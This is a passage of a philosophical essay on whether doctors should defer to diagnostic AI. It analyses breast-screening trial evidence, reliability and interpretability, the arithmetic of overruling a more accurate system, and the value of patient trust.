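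These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from clinic to clinic, but they often won't. A specialist clinic may see larger tumours, which are easier to spot, and more patients with harmless conditions that resemble cancer. This is one reason to be careful with figures from trials that deliberately included many people with disease, such as the trial of the retinal-screening device IDx-DR.

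### The MASAI trial

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, programs that flag findings in images or during procedures have the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In MASAI, the main breast-screening trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in Sweden to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. They excluded 19 of the women from the analysis.

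The 52,872 women in the control group had standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. For the 53,043 women in the AI group, a program first assessed each mammogram. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the program highlighting suspicious areas for them.

An interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the whole trial, they found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI (338 women) and 5.0 without it (262 women). Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reports early-stage invasive cancers in 270 women in the AI group and 217 in the control group. Radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

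The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are often more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, so if a new method catches more of the dangerous ones, fewer interval cancers should appear afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group, or 1.55 per 1,000 women, and 93 in the control group, or 1.76 per 1,000.

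AI-supported screening had 12% fewer interval cancers than double reading, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning here that AI-supported screening did not lead to over 20% more interval cancers than double reading. It succeeded, because the top of the range, 18%, is below that limit. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41), although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report based on the journal's announcement, states the 12% as a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000, or about one woman in 4,800.

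The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89), large (38 versus 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 versus 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need some care because they are based on different totals. Each total combines the cancers found at screening with those that appeared in the interval afterwards, giving 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, even though participants were randomly assigned to groups of almost the same size. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later in the AI group.

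Chance may explain part of the remaining 65. Some of those cancers would probably have been diagnosed after the follow-up ended, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms, so finding them raised the measured sensitivity but harmed the women. The European panel thinks the extra cancers suggest benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are more likely to be harmless, and this too counts in AI's favour. But small tumours are the ones screening is most likely to find needlessly. Results from later screening rounds, and eventually data on deaths, would be better evidence.

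MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not measure the accuracy of AI alone. Gommers says the trial does not support replacing radiologists. It also does not show that they are needed, because it had no group without them.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) discusses "complementarity", which a human and an AI system achieve if they make fewer errors together than either would alone. This is the result that a defender of joint decisions would most like to have. MASAI could test only whether radiologists made fewer errors with the program than without it. It leaves open whether the radiologists improved on the program or sometimes dismissed its correct warnings, which experiments on clinicians overruling AI examine more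 directly. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of highlighting suspicious areas.

An even larger trial began in November 2026. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years at 30 UK sites. The trial, EDITH, will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist, instead of the current two, when AI assists. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026) reports that one group's images will go to the AI before the specialists and another group's afterwards. The researchers also want to check that AI does not lead to needless recalls or the diagnosis of minor changes that would never have caused symptoms. Since a specialist will still look at every scan, EDITH will not measure AI alone either.

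### How rarely anyone measures outcomes

Few clinical AI products have evidence like MASAI's behind them. According to an October 2025 summit report in the medical journal JAMA, AI tools can have important effects on health, good or bad, but often nobody quantifies them because evaluation is very difficult or no rule requires it. Tobey and colleagues write that the report also notes that a developer can get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without showing that its tool improves patients' health. Doctors therefore can't treat clearance as proof of benefit.

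Later that month, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a study of roughly 1,000 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not been clinically tested, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. One of the researchers said that if nobody has tested an AI on people, "then people become the test". The finding shows that an untested device can reach patients and that its faults may be discovered only once it is used on them. It doesn't show how many of the devices still in use are unsafe, because recalled devices are not a fair sample of all devices.

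The tracking view holds that reliance should follow the evidence. Most products have been tested only on stored images or benchmark cases, so on this view reliance on them should be tentative, however high their scores. The same standard applies to doctors, though. Few patients know their dermatologist's diagnostic sensitivity, and hardly any studies have randomised patients to see a particular dermatologist or not.

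### New hospitals, later years and smaller groups

A program's accuracy can fall when the program is used at a new hospital. During training it learns whatever patterns help it predict the answers, and some of them may reflect the local scanner, patients or way of recording things. Durán and Jongsma (2021) write in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, but they give no figures. MASAI's results may not hold everywhere either, since the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

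Clinicians seem well aware of this. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* and found that their trust in AI depended partly on local validation. The physicians Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed wanted estimates to reflect differences between hospitals and surgical teams. They also pointed out that a model trained on patients with outdated heart pumps will do worse for patients with new ones.

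Local validation is good advice, but it takes many patients. A hospital that screens 10,000 people at 0.6% prevalence will see only about 60 cancers. If the program finds 54 of them, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be between about 80% and 95%.

The problem is worse for smaller groups of patients. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 93% for nine tenths of the people with cancer and 63% for the remaining tenth. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses more than a third of the cancers in the smaller group. Among 60 cancers, about six would be in that group, and the hospital could learn almost nothing from whether the program found four or five of them. Ferrario and colleagues warn that the combined performance of doctors and AI can hide failures in the same way. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but the researchers did not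 collect data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether it was consistent across those groups too.

A doctor who wants to know the accuracy for patients like Brendan must decide which patients to count, because he belongs to many groups at once, by age, illness, medication and hospital. The more narrowly she defines the group, the more relevant its figure is to him, but the fewer patients there are to calculate it from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It applies to a doctor's own experience as much as to software.

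Accuracy can also drift over time, even if nobody changes the program. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer program that learns to rate doubtful scans as more serious if the patient lives near a toxic factory. This is correct while the factory is running. Five years later the factory closes and the local risk disappears, but the program still rates these patients' doubtful scans as more serious, and some of them have surgery they don't need. The same could plausibly happen with any program that learns from old records.

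Developers also change programs deliberately. MASAI recruited its last participant in 2022 and published its main outcome in 2026, so a hospital that buys AI now may well get a later version than the one the trial tested. Véliz and colleagues contrast this with aspirin. Doctors used it for many years before anyone understood how it worked, but its mechanism stayed the same while people learned from experience what it did.

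### Believing a system nobody can inspect

Suppose a program has done well in good trials on patients like Brendan, but nobody can explain how it reached its conclusion about him. Dr Smith might reasonably ask whether she is justified in believing it.

One answer is that the doctor needs an explanation first. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports that the philosopher Alex London argues careful testing matters more. Durán and Jongsma defend a related view, but they doubt explanations for a different reason. To explain an opaque program, developers usually run a second program that produces something readable, such as a heat map showing which parts of a scan mattered. But the doctor then has to believe the heat map is accurate, and she can't inspect the second program either.

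Durán and Jongsma's own account is computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A person with good eyesight can justifiably believe that there is a cup on the table without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma apply this to a hypothetical system that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their account, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system gives trustworthy results most of the time.

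They then need to say how anyone could know that the system is reliable without looking inside it. They use four indicators from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek:

- Verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, for instance, a poor simplification.
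- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses of such systems.
- The judgement of experts, which Durán and Jongsma think matters especially in medicine.

In his 2025 chapter, Durán adds that reliability is more than a track record, because it is a tendency to produce true results in most cases, including cases that haven't arisen yet. On this account, a program that got its first 50 scans right by luck was never reliable. Good practice in building, testing and maintaining a program gives people reason to think its success was not luck. The chapter groups the indicators of reliability into technical performance, scientific practice and the ways a community comes to accept a method, and the program that sorted faces had only the first of these.

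Véliz and colleagues object that a program can be reliable in one place and at one time without being reliable everywhere and forever. They also find Durán and Jongsma unclear about transparency, which the article calls unnecessary in one place and necessary but not sufficient in another. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that they never meant their list of indicators to be complete or ranked, and that different indicators justify different degrees of trust. This answers much of the first objection, because a hospital can add local monitoring or a randomised trial to the list. But it also means the theory gives less guidance. Dr Smith can't use an unranked list to decide what to believe about a program with excellent technical scores and a poor record at two hospitals.

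Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three further challenges. The first is how the properties that are supposed to make an algorithm reliable pass any justification on to its results. The second is whether anyone can assess an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features, and the third is opacity about errors. The first is a fair challenge to the 2025 chapter, in which Durán says he will not discuss what property confers reliability or how it works. He draws a comparison with the microscope, which scientists trust because of the laws of optics, trained observers and a community that can reject a bad observation. The laws of optics explain why a microscope works, but no comparable theory explains why a particular neural network reads moles correctly.

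The screening example creates a more serious difficulty. In the programme with 0.6% prevalence, the test gives the right answer for 9,497 people out of 10,000, so it is reliable in the ordinary sense of being right most of the time. Yet nine in ten of its positive results are wrong. Whether Dr Smith is justified in believing a positive result depends on whether we describe the process that produced it as "this test", which is reliable, or as "positive results from this test in screening", which is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. The narrower description is clearly more useful to a doctor, because she knows that the result is positive and that the patient came for screening. But once she uses that description, she can answer her question from the predictive value, and the general claim that the test is reliable adds little.

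Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. Their example is a program that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the program and are trying to keep the baby safe. Smart, James and colleagues similarly argue that reliability cannot supply the moral justification that some uses of AI require.

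## The argument that reliance should follow accuracy

Good evidence can justify Dr Smith in believing a program's diagnosis. Whether she should act on it when she disagrees depends also on what she owes Brendan. Defenders of the tracking view therefore need moral premises as well as test results, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Patients go to a doctor for a correct diagnosis, so that they can get the right treatment.
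2. If a doctor knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is, she should treat it as an expert and bring her verdict into line with it.
3. If she overrules such a source, she should expect to make more mistakes than if she had followed it.
4. Mistakes in diagnosis harm patients, so a rule that leads to more of them harms patients.
5. So doctors should follow the more accurate source, and the law should not reserve the decision for the less accurate one.

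The first premise leaves out that patients may also want to understand their condition and have somebody listen to them, as Pozzi and colleagues point out. But most people with a suspicious mole want above all to know whether it is cancer, and the argument is strongest for them. Choices that depend on a patient's values need to be considered separately.

The second premise comes from Bjerring and Busch, who assume a future system that outperforms the best specialists. They set aside the faults of present systems, such as results that other researchers struggle to reproduce, so their principle does not establish that doctors should defer to any particular program. They also allow exceptions, since a doctor might have practical know-how that nobody can put into software, or a patient might have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis.

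In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm about a treatment. Only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. Many of these future doctors seem to reject the principle that reliance should follow accuracy, but a student who accepts it could have given the same answer, because the students weren't told that the algorithm was more accurate than the physician.

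### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

A doctor can ask a human expert for reasons, but many AI systems cannot give any. Alex London replies that medicine has never required an explanation of how its treatments work. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote his examples, including aspirin and lithium, before criticising his conclusion. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although nobody is sure why it works.

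London thinks patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor can explain it. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless patients get something in return for the lost accuracy. His view has some support from a citizens' jury, whose members were less likely to favor explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

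Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory gave them a clear reason for each operation, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false.

Bjerring and Busch think London's comparison fails. A family doctor may not know how a new blood test works, but somebody does, whereas nobody can explain a black-box system's output. Even when a drug's mechanism is unknown, the doctor can tell a patient who took part in the trials and how large the effect was. A deep-learning system might rely on a combination of factors that makes no sense to anyone, such as coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

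This reply compares the wrong things. Facts about who took part in a drug trial are evidence that the drug works, and a properly tested program comes with the same kind of evidence. The MASAI researchers could say how AI-supported screening did for women of different ages and breast densities without explaining how the program read a mammogram. The coffee and the holidays correspond to the drug's unknown chemistry. London's comparison is weaker in another respect, because a drug is the same chemical in every hospital, while a program's accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to another. But the remedy is to test the program again, and an explanation would be a poor substitute for that.

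### When overruling helps

Part of the third premise is arithmetic. Take the dermatologist who is right about 80% of moles and the system that is right about 90%. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that a mole that fools the system is no more likely than any other to fool her. Out of 100 moles, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 72 | 8 |
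| Dermatologist wrong | 18 | 2 |

The dermatologist and the system disagree about 26 moles, and the system is right about 18 of them (69%). The clinic gets 80 moles right if it always follows the dermatologist and 90 if it always follows the system.

But she doesn't have to treat every disagreement alike. Suppose she overrules it in half of the 8 cases where only she is right, and in a tenth of the 18 where only the system is right. She corrects 4 errors and creates 1.8, so accuracy rises to 92.2%.

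When there are only two possible answers and she and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. Each time she overrules the AI, she either corrects an error or creates one, so overruling improves accuracy only if she is right more than half the times she does it. If she overrules a share *h* of the 8 cases where she is right and a share *f* of the 18 where the AI is right, accuracy in per cent is 90 + 8*h* − 18*f*. This is above 90 only if *h* is more than 2.25 times *f*. If she overruled half of all disagreements at random, accuracy would fall to 85%.

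The third premise is therefore too strong. A doctor can improve on a source that is more accurate than she is, provided she can tell when to overrule it. Feeling sure is not enough, since she probably felt sure about many of the 18 as well. Experiments are needed to show whether real clinicians can tell when to overrule. Pozzi and colleagues note that there is little documentation of patients harmed by a wrong overruling, and their own example is a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where somebody overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. One accident shows that the danger exists, but not how often doctors are right when they overrule.

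When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the requirement is looser because both sources may be wrong. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another adds no error, so she only needs to correct more errors than she creates.

The condition also weights all errors equally, which is plainly wrong for moles. Suppose 60 moles in 1,000 are cancerous, and the system and the dermatologist are each as accurate on cancerous moles as on harmless ones. The system will label 86 moles cancerous that the dermatologist thinks are harmless, and 75 of those will be harmless. If she overruled the system on all 86, accuracy would rise from 90% to about 96%, but the clinic would miss about 17 cancers instead of 6.

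When the system suspects cancer and the doctor thinks the mole is harmless, the chance of cancer is about one in eight. When the doctor suspects cancer and the system labels the mole harmless, the chance is about 3%. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless operation, the doctor should follow the system in both cases, even though it is usually wrong when it alone suspects cancer. Someone who thought a missed cancer was 50 times as bad would remove the mole whenever either the doctor or the system suspected cancer. Defenders of the view that reliance should follow accuracy should therefore consider how much harm each kind of error does, not just how many errors there are.

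### Shared errors and private information

In practice the errors are probably not independent. An unusual mole is hard for everybody, and a system that learned from dermatologists' labels may have learned their mistakes too. Suppose the dermatologist and the system both get the same 6 moles in 100 wrong, instead of the same 2. Then only the dermatologist is right in 4 cases, and only the system is right in 14. They disagree less often, and the system is right in 78% of their disagreements.

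Shared errors weaken the case for overruling the AI, because they leave the dermatologist fewer errors to catch. If she also made all ten of the system's errors, she could never improve on it. But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. Pozzi and colleagues adopt the term "false confirmation" for cases in which a doctor and a system agree and are both wrong, which makes the doctor more confident in a mistake. About 3% of the verdicts the dermatologist and the system agree on are wrong if their errors are independent, compared with about 7% for the shared errors described above.

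Some evidence suggests that doctors and machines make different mistakes. Hanhart and Zohar describe a clinician's errors as idiosyncratic, whereas a system's errors fall on whole groups of patients in every institution that runs it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Max Planck study of over 40,000 diagnoses across 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined humans and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone, because humans and AI made complementary errors. This is good evidence that doctors' input can make AI diagnoses more accurate, but weaker evidence for letting one doctor overrule the AI, since pooling many opinions is a different procedure.

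A doctor may also know things that the system doesn't. A dermatologist can feel the mole and ask the patient whether it has changed. The retinal specialists in Bjerring and Busch's example came much closer to the machine's performance once they could see patients' histories. Bjerring and Busch avoid the problem by assuming that future systems will have more information than any expert. They also discuss a reviewer's suggestion that a junior doctor, who may have less information than a senior one, could have a stronger duty to defer to the system.

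Pozzi and colleagues doubt that software can take in everything a patient conveys. In their example of an elderly patient with a small clot in the lung, the doctor can see that the patient is stable, while the system may have little information beyond his scan and records.

The best reason for letting a doctor overrule a more accurate system is that the doctor has information the system lacks. This reason is itself about accuracy, and it is one of the exceptions that Lange allows. It no longer applies once the system has the information. If a nurse could type "burned here last week" into the program, the dermatologist would have one less reason to overrule it.

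### Two experts who disagree

In Grote and Berens's version of the mole case, the dermatologist and the algorithm are about equally confident, and she can't ask for the reasons behind its verdict. Philosophers debate what to do when an equally competent person disagrees with you. On the "equal weight" view, you should give their opinion as much weight as your own, while on the "steadfast" view, you may keep your own. Neither view gives the dermatologist a reason to defer, since giving equal weight to two opposite verdicts would leave her undecided. So Grote and Berens also had to appeal to the algorithm's training. Pozzi and colleagues think this moves too quickly from good performance to expert status, partly because researchers often exaggerate how well AI does against doctors.

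Measured track records would help her more than stated confidence. A system that is right nine times in ten gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its verdict, and her own record gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. If their errors are independent and both diagnoses are equally common, the combined odds are 9 to 4 in the system's favour, the same 69% as before.

This also answers one of Pozzi and colleagues' objections to calling AI an epistemic authority. They use the philosopher Keren's definition, on which an authority's word gives other people a reason to disregard the rest of their evidence. The dermatologist doesn't have to disregard any of hers. Her own verdict still lowers the chance that the system is right from 90% to 69%, so she may follow the system but be much less sure of the answer than if she had agreed with it.

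When she is that unsure, she has a good reason to look for more evidence. Pozzi and colleagues complain that participants in the debate treat disagreement as an obstacle, when it could prompt a doctor to repeat a test or reconsider the dose. The mole case supports them. If her errors and the system's are independent, 8 of the system's 10 mistakes are among the 26 disputed moles, so a clinic that can re-examine only about a quarter of its patients can re-check most of those mistakes by choosing the disputed cases.

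Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second opinion from another doctor when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the doctor in charge. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and a machine cannot.

Their rule is surprisingly accurate. If the second dermatologist is also right 80% of the time, makes independent errors and has the deciding vote, the clinic gets 92.8% of moles right, which is more than the system does alone. But disputed moles are probably harder than average, and she may lean towards the first dermatologist's opinion if she has heard it. The rule beats the system only if she is right about more than 69% of the disputed moles, because the system is right about 69% of them. She should therefore examine each mole before she learns of the other two assessments.

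Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a blood clot may not have time for a second opinion, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. They also object that the rule assumes nothing is wrong when doctor and machine agree. The first two objections apply mainly to emergencies and to treatment. For moles, the main drawback is that about a quarter of patients would need a second dermatologist, and many clinics could not spare the time.

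*Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, from TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, suggests that agreement between experts is likely to increase patients' trust. A doctor may therefore be tempted to keep quiet about a disagreement with the AI. But a patient deciding whether to have surgery would want to know about it. In the mole case, a verdict that the dermatologist and the AI both reached is about 97% likely to be right, compared with 69% for an AI verdict that the dermatologist disputed.

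### Accuracy and interpretability

The fourth premise depends on the assumption that greater accuracy will benefit the patient. Hatherley and colleagues argue that this does not happen automatically, because a less accurate program can sometimes lead to better health if it is interpretable, meaning that users can understand how it produces its outputs. Doctors may ignore a black box or misread its results, in which case patients do not benefit from its extra accuracy.

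Suppose a hospital can choose between a black box that is right 90% of the time and an interpretable program that is right 87% of the time. A dermatologist using the black box can't tell when it is wrong, so she overrules it in a random half of the cases where they disagree, and accuracy falls to 85%. The interpretable program shows her its reasons. She overrules it in half the cases where only she is right and a tenth of those where only the program is right, and accuracy rises to about 90.5%. The less accurate program therefore leads to better decisions, though the result is only half a point better than following the black box every time.

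These numbers are invented, but they show that someone who holds the tracking view can accept the objection. The hospital should compare doctors' results with each program and choose the one that leads to fewer harmful errors. It might find that the black box would lead to fewer if doctors followed it more often. Hatherley and colleagues say that even if doctors' preference for interpretable programs is a prejudice, designers may have to cater to it. Designers may be excused for this, but doctors would still be at fault for a prejudice that harms their patients.

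In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. One said it "doesn't have to be very accurate" for that. This is reasonable if pathologists examine the rest of the slide just as carefully. Otherwise, they could miss a cancer in an area the program left unmarked.

Another advantage of interpretable programs is that people can find mistakes in them. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see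 the effect of asthma and correct it.

London would respond to this kind of case by testing a program on the decision it will be used for. The network predicted well who would die after the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. He is right that these are different tasks. But a trial that sent patients with asthma home might have revealed the mistake through their deaths, and reading the model was a much safer way to find it.

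Hospitals may also have to choose between accuracy and interpretability less often than people assume. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simpler, interpretable models can often match the accuracy of neural networks, especially on structured data such as test results and ages. Where they do, a hospital should use the interpretable model.

### Should every system have to explain itself?

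Another way to avoid the choice is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, such as a heat map or a similar earlier case. Like Durán and Jongsma, Hatherley and colleagues doubt that these approximate explanations are faithful to the system. They add that highlighting part of an image gives a doctor who disagrees with the system little reason to change her mind.

Pozzi and colleagues cite Babic, Gerke and others, who doubt that explanations help users understand a system. They also cite research suggesting that explanations can give a false sense of justification. If that is right, a law requiring explanations from every medical AI could keep accurate programs out of hospitals without helping doctors catch errors.

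*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy. In the mole case, a useful explanation would lead the dermatologist to overrule the system more often in the 8 cases where only she is right, without overruling it much more often in the other 18. A merely persuasive explanation would lead her to overrule it less often in both groups.

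*Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* takes a middle position, that explanations should be available on request but doctors have no duty to give one every time. This would suit Dr Smith, who finds reasons more useful when she disputes a result than when she would have reached the same diagnosis herself. It would not help with false confirmation, since she is unlikely to question a mistake she shares.

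### The average doctor and the average patient

Berz objects to inferring a legal duty from average accuracy. A program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. A dermatologist who is right about 95% of moles has no reason to defer to a system that is right about 90%. The second premise doesn't imply that she should, because it applies only to sources more accurate than she is.

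But she may not know which kind of dermatologist she is. To show that her 95% was not just luck, she would need reliable answers for roughly 200 moles, and she is unlikely to have biopsy results for the ones she left alone. Many doctors would like to believe they are the exception, so without evidence of her own accuracy, she has to start from the figures for doctors like her.

Berz also worries that a rule based on averages would help most patients while exposing racial minorities and people with rare conditions to more errors. Suppose a tenth of moles are unusual, and the system correctly diagnoses 63% of those and 93% of the rest. If the dermatologist correctly diagnoses 80% of both kinds, a clinic that followed her for the unusual moles and the system for the rest would get 91.7% right, compared with 90% if it always followed the system. The tracking view supports this exception, even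 if it applies to very few patients.

The argument gives less guidance when nobody has measured the system's accuracy for the smaller group. It would be a guess to assume either that the system's average accuracy applies to that group or that the dermatologist does better. Checking the system and the dermatologist against biopsy results would be more useful than a general rule in favour of either.

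Berz concludes that statistical superiority cannot by itself create a duty to defer to a tool. Regulators must also have approved the tool, a body such as NICE must have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information to judge its output. Once a tool meets these conditions, Berz would expect a doctor who doesn't use it to explain why, and unease alone would not be a sufficient reason. This is close to the tracking view, but with stricter requirements for the evidence.

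### Mary's question

Bjerring and Busch accept the duty to defer but think it conflicts with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. They imagine Mary, a patient whose doctor consults a black-box system that predicts an aggressive breast cancer far better than any human expert. The system puts her risk at 92%. When she asks why, the doctor can only tell her how accurate the system has been.

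In a second version, the system ranks removing both breasts far above the hormone treatment Mary would prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each, but he can't explain why her preferred treatment scored so badly. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make a properly informed decision.

How much Mary loses without an explanation depends on why she wants one. If she wants to know how likely the hormone treatment is to fail, a well-tested system can give her a good estimate without explaining it. But the low score might depend on an old record that she once stopped taking her tablets. An explanation would let her correct the record, and the system might then give a better recommendation. Asking for the reason can therefore improve accuracy as well as give her a share in the decision.

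Giving Mary's doctor the final say would not solve the problem. If he replaced the system's estimate with his own, she could understand the reason for the figure, but the figure would be more likely to be wrong. Patient-centred care protects her part in the decision, and she can refuse the operation no matter who estimated her risk.

Bjerring and Busch also argue that a doctor may believe the system's recommendation is the best one and still expect his patient to reject it because nobody can explain it. Suppose the system's advice is right for 90 patients in 100 and the doctor's for 80. If a fifth of patients refuse the system's advice and none refuse the doctor's, 72 get the right treatment when the doctor passes on the system's advice, and 80 when he gives his own.

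Anyone who values accuracy for the sake of patients' health has to take into account the patients who refuse the system's advice. But their refusals favour the doctor's advice only while they continue, and some patients might accept the system's advice if he showed them its record. If he gives the less accurate advice without mentioning the system's, he keeps his patients' trust by hiding something they would want to know.

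## Patient trust as a value to protect

A doctor who hides a better source of advice may keep his patient's trust. Whether that trust is worth keeping depends on why trust matters in the first place. People who want to protect it tend to make three claims at once:

- Trust is useful, because patients who trust their doctors seek care sooner, tell them more and follow their treatment.
- Trust is good in itself, whatever it does for anyone's health.
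- The law should protect trust.

Someone can accept that trust is useful without accepting the rest of the protection view. If trust matters only because it makes people healthier, it can be weighed against accuracy, which matters for the same reason, and the tracking view can accommodate it. The protection view requires trust to be good in itself, or nearly so, and needs a further argument for involving the law.

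### What trust does for health

In *The Importance of Trust for Ethics, Law, and Public Policy*, the legal scholar Mark Hall (2005) argues that trust is both useful and good in itself. He describes its practical benefits as "hypothesized or shown", without separating the two in that phrase. Hall, Dugan and colleagues (2001) had complained in *Trust in Physicians and Medical Institutions* that "little is known about what difference trust actually makes".

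*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis, has since pooled the results of 47 studies with 34,817 participants. Each study measured patients' trust with an established questionnaire and compared the scores with some result of their care. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
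|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 47 | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| Satisfaction | 15 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Health behaviours | 21 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Symptoms | 13 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure | 15 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.03 |

The association between trust and satisfaction is large but the least informative. A patient who likes her doctor will probably give high marks on both questionnaires, so they may partly measure the same thing. Health behaviours, such as taking medicine and going for screening, matter more here, but their correlation with trust is small, at 0.14. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 54 in 100 of the more trusting half of patients would have better habits than the typical patient, compared with 46 in 100 of the less trusting half. Trust had no detectable association with objective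 measures.

Even these figures may be too high. Birkhäuer and colleagues found signs of upward bias, and better studies tended to report weaker associations. The average association was 0.27 in studies that reported correlations but only 0.05 in those that reported yes-or-no data.

The studies also provide little evidence about whether trust improves outcomes. Dr Smith has helped Brendan manage his pain for 15 years, and he trusts her. His trust may have helped the treatment work, perhaps by making him more likely to take his tablets. But he may trust her because the treatment worked, or he may be a conscientious man who takes his tablets and thinks well of doctors. Measuring trust before the outcome would help to separate these explanations, but only four of the 47 studies clearly did so. Together, those four gave a correlation of 0.23, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45, which includes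 zero, meaning no association.

*Meeting the challenges of the 21st century*, a review of the wider literature, similarly reports that an older systematic review found little evidence that trust affects the results of treatment. Most later studies were one-off surveys or interviews, and only a handful tested an intervention.

On the other hand, the meta-analysis could have missed the most plausible benefit of trust. Every study took place in a health care setting, so people who distrust doctors too much to see one were mostly left out. If trust mainly helps by making people willing to seek care, studies of people already receiving it will underestimate the value of trust.

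Even a small effect of trust on health behaviours could matter, but only if many patients lost trust. Suppose that a clinic's doctors get 80% of diagnoses right and a system gets 90%, and that the whole association between trust and health behaviours is causal. Suppose also that all the patients start in the more trusting half, and that letting the system decide moves some of them into the less trusting half. With the doctors deciding, about 44 patients in 100 would get the right diagnosis and also have better habits than the typical patient. With the system deciding, the figure would fall to 41 if every patient moved to the less trusting half, but it would stay above 44 unless about two thirds of them did. That would be a huge loss of trust, and assuming that the whole association is causal already favours protecting trust.

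### Trust for its own sake

Hall argues that trust is valuable in itself because it affects the emotional and interpersonal side of the doctor-patient relationship. But this is also an effect of trust, so it doesn't quite establish that trust is good apart from its effects.

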